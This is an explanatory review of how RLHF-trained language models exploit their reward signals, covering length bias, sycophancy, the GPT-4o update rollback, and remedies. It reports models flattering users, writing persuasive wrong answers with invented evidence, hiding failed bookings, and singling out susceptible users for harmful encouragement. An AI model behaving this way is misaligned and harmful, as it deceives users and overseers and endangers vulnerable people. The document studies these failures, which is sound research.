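| Answers to choose from | Gain if β = 0.25 | Gain if β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
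| 10 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 0.94 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 0.66 | 1.16 |

With the higher β, choosing from 150 answers works better than choosing from 60,000. Gao and colleagues found that β falls steadily as the reward model gets larger, so a larger one can withstand more optimisation. They chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then confirmed its predictions with 60,000.

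They suggest that the gold score falls mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike any the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when they are far too long.

More comparisons also help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gain in the gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would increase it by only 41%. The same curve fitted well when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. They also worked out that the drift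 a dataset can support grows with the logarithm of its size. They have tested the law with best-of-n sampling and a mathematical approximation of reinforcement learning, but not yet with human ratings or by training a policy.

Developers can also train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), this leads to the same overoptimisation, sometimes before the model has gone through the data once. The effect of the language model's size is less clear. Gao and colleagues tried two sizes, and the gold score peaked at almost the same drift for both. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a study of direct training in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion. It also cites work on other tasks in which more capable agents often exploited a flawed reward more.

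In all the experiments with a gold model, that model's judgement is correct by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the separate problem that human raters may choose an answer that only appears to be what they want.

### Longer answers

Language models often write longer answers after RLHF. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the improvement in reward came from length alone. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of comparisons, then grouped the answers by length and checked whether the reward had risen within each group. The table gives lengths in tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes.

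| Source of the comparisons | Average length before | Average length after | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings of answers to questions | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Votes on a technical forum | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| Conversations generated by a model | 59 | 94 | 27% |

Length mattered less for the forum answers, probably because they were already close to the maximum length.

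The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. On the human-rated questions, AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. The judges may also have been biased towards length, but that can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave even longer answers, which won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues think the drift penalty prevented repetitive padding, so the model had to lengthen its answers by adding detail.

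Longer answers can be better, and the raters slightly preferred them, but the reward model exaggerated this preference. When the researchers balanced the human comparisons so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. The model had apparently learned to judge quality mostly by length.

### Agreement

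**Sycophancy** means seeking people's approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user who is wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five AI assistants tested. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its correct answer.

To see whether raters encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had used for training. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model used the results to predict the rater's choice. It was right 71.3% of the time. Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors, although no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful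 answers.

Sharma and colleagues then collected 266 common misconceptions and tested the reward model behind Claude 2. It gave a higher score to a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception than to a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but for the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so they erred partly because they could not tell which answer was true.

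Reinforcement learning against this reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy, while best-of-n sampling with it reduced others. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so raters' comparisons can't be its only source.

Later work also suggests that raters reward agreement only in some circumstances. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of comparisons and accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. The answers people preferred were slightly more validating on average, but the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. A reward model that learns from these cases to agree with the user may also agree with users who are wrong.

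### Persuasive wrong answers

If raters can't check an answer, a model can gain approval by making its mistakes more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for this with two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and people had three minutes to judge whether it was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and experienced student programmers had ten minutes to judge whether it worked. The researchers knew the correct answers and paid people more for accurate judgements.

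After RLHF, the models were hardly more accurate, but people approved of their answers more often. The last two columns show how often people accepted a wrong answer.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
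| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The arguments had become more coherent and their evidence more convincing, even when the model had invented it. The faulty programs were harder to read and passed the simple tests that people tried. People spent slightly longer on the programs written after training than on those written before, so they had not become lazier.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code for the story task. The code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions no longer had enough information to answer, and it gave the reward model none of the story. The language model could therefore still learn to give answers that sounded right, but it had little chance of learning to give correct ones. When they gave both models the full story, switched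 to a newer language model and used the general chatbot ratings, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

Wen's team replied, in a section of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that truncation is common in practice and that real raters don't have time to check long documents either. That is a reasonable defence of leaving the story out of the reward model's input, but less so of leaving it out of the language model's. So the story results are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, though they do show what can happen when a model can't do the task but can still influence the rater. The programming result is stronger, although its reward came from two tests chosen to resemble the raters' checks rather than from a model of their ratings. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming models, and they would be "somewhat surprised"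 if truncation explained most of the programming result.

### Singling out susceptible users

Companies can also train on feedback from their users, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this with simulated users, who asked for emotional support, help with a booking, advice about a risky decision or an opinion on politics. The researchers repeatedly collected feedback on the model's latest answers and trained it on that feedback. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging harmful plans and hiding failed bookings, because the simulated users rewarded it for doing so.

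In the emotional-support setting, the researchers then made only some users susceptible to this kind of encouragement. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and behaved properly with almost everyone else.

Suppose the 2% of users who are susceptible approve only of encouragement and everyone else approves only of honest advice. A model that always gives honest advice gets 98% approval and one that always encourages gets 2%, but a model that can tell the users apart gets 100%. Cobot's designers had deliberately given each LambdaMOO user a separate policy, whereas here a single model learned to treat users differently because that got more approval.

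Paid raters are less exposed to this. The model usually has no information about the person who will rate an answer, so it can exploit only habits that many raters share.

Standard tests of sycophancy often showed no difference between the trained models and the original, and showed none at all when 2% of users were susceptible. Real people may not behave like the simulated users, and it would be unethical to run the emotional-support experiment on them. But the result requires only that a small minority reward bad advice and give some sign of who they are.

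### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

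The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly raised. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The other tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, so the company released it.

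The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even if its metrics were good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some models early.

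The trial with users could not have reliably revealed the problem, because it measured approval, which the training had also rewarded. Tesauro had a similar difficulty in 1992, when the weaker backgammon player scored higher on a test of agreement with the expert. OpenAI rediscovered this lesson, and its account doesn't mention such earlier work. The account doesn't prove that the thumbs-up reward was to blame. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report results from removing one change at a time.

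### How current models do

Recent models do well on the older tests of sycophancy. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested four of them on three kinds of question adapted from Sharma's work, with two ways of prompting. It found no sycophantic answers in 22 of the 24 combinations of model, question and prompt, and takes this as a sign that the tests have become too easy.

Models do worse in longer conversations. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user send eight widely used models five messages per scenario, across 500 scenarios, adapting the pressure to the model's replies. An AI judge scored separately whether the model stuck to the evidence and whether it responded appropriately to the user's feelings. Under sustained pressure, the models tended to give in. When the researchers told them to put accuracy first, they became cold and dismissive instead. The failure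 rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, when possible, kept one that another model had failed.

Progress between generations has been uneven. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reported average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Google's Gemini 2.0, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0, where higher is worse. The rise was statistically reliable but small. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) describes Anthropic's own audit, which used a scale from 1 to 10. Claude Opus 5 scored 1.77 and its successor, Opus 5.5, scored 1.60, based on about 4,000 automated investigations of each.

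### Flattery and going in circles

Knox and Stone's circling robots had also earned more predicted approval while failing at their task. The mountain-car experiment with frozen reward models is the closest parallel, because in that experiment, as in the last step of RLHF, nobody was watching who could have changed the rewards.

But the maze trainers, though too generous, were mostly right to praise a step forward, whereas a rater who chooses a flattering falsehood has misjudged the answer itself. Ignoring later rewards stopped the robots from circling, but it would not reduce flattery, because RLHF for chatbots normally has no later rewards to ignore.

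The maze trainers could also see the robot going wrong and change how they rewarded it. Standard RLHF doesn't use this ability once the reward model replaces the raters. Even if raters did watch, they could not correct an error they didn't notice.

RLHF researchers rediscovered that programs exploit their teachers' habits. Gao, Sharma, Wen and their colleagues don't cite the earlier work on human reward, such as Knox and Stone's or the work on Cobot. Gao and colleagues start instead from Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Wen and colleagues do mention a boat in a video game that learned to circle and hit the same target repeatedly, which is a positive circuit, though no human teacher gave the reward.

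### Remedies

The **drift penalty** is already part of standard RLHF. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping training early. At any given amount of drift, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, although they warned that this might depend on their settings. Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty and cut the average answer to the human-rated questions from 230 tokens to 120, but AI judges preferred the answers from ordinary RLHF 55% of the time. In the model-generated conversations, the larger penalty didn't shorten the answers. The penalty applies to every change in the model's behaviour, so it limits improvements as well as flattery.

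Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust any high score they disagree on. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes such **ensembles** as a practical way to reduce overoptimisation. They can expose a mistake that only one model makes, but if all the models have learned from raters who like agreement, they will all score flattery highly.

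Fresh comparisons let raters judge the answers the model has started to give. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that dividing reinforcement learning into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds β × d × log k to the final gold score. Four rounds would add about 1.4 × β × d, and sixteen rounds twice as much. They calculated this from simplifying assumptions and did not test it. The calculation also assumes that the new judgements are correct. When Williams and colleagues collected new feedback in every round, the model's behaviour became more extreme because the simulated users kept rewarding it.

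A **rubric** gives a human or AI judge written criteria to apply. Sharma and colleagues used a similar but simple method. They put a request for truthful answers before each conversation that the reward model scored, and selecting answers by the new scores reduced sycophancy. Williams and colleagues used an AI judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data, in one version with a written set of principles. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking task, it stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the judge often missed. Adding ordinary safety training helped less. Even when it made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's results on standard tests. The coldness that Pulipaka and colleagues observed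 suggests that a rubric that penalises only false agreement may also reward a model for ignoring how the user feels.

**Checkable rewards** replace the rater's judgement with a test of whether an answer is correct. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness, their models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people much less often. TD-Gammon had benefited in the same way by learning from who won the game. But the check has to be thorough. The programming problems came with an average of 34 tests each, and the models that misled people had trained on only the two easiest. For most of what people ask chatbots, such as whether to send an angry complaint about a colleague, there is no test to run. Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that no change to training has yet been shown to fix sycophancy, and cite work in which even carefully filtered data produced it.
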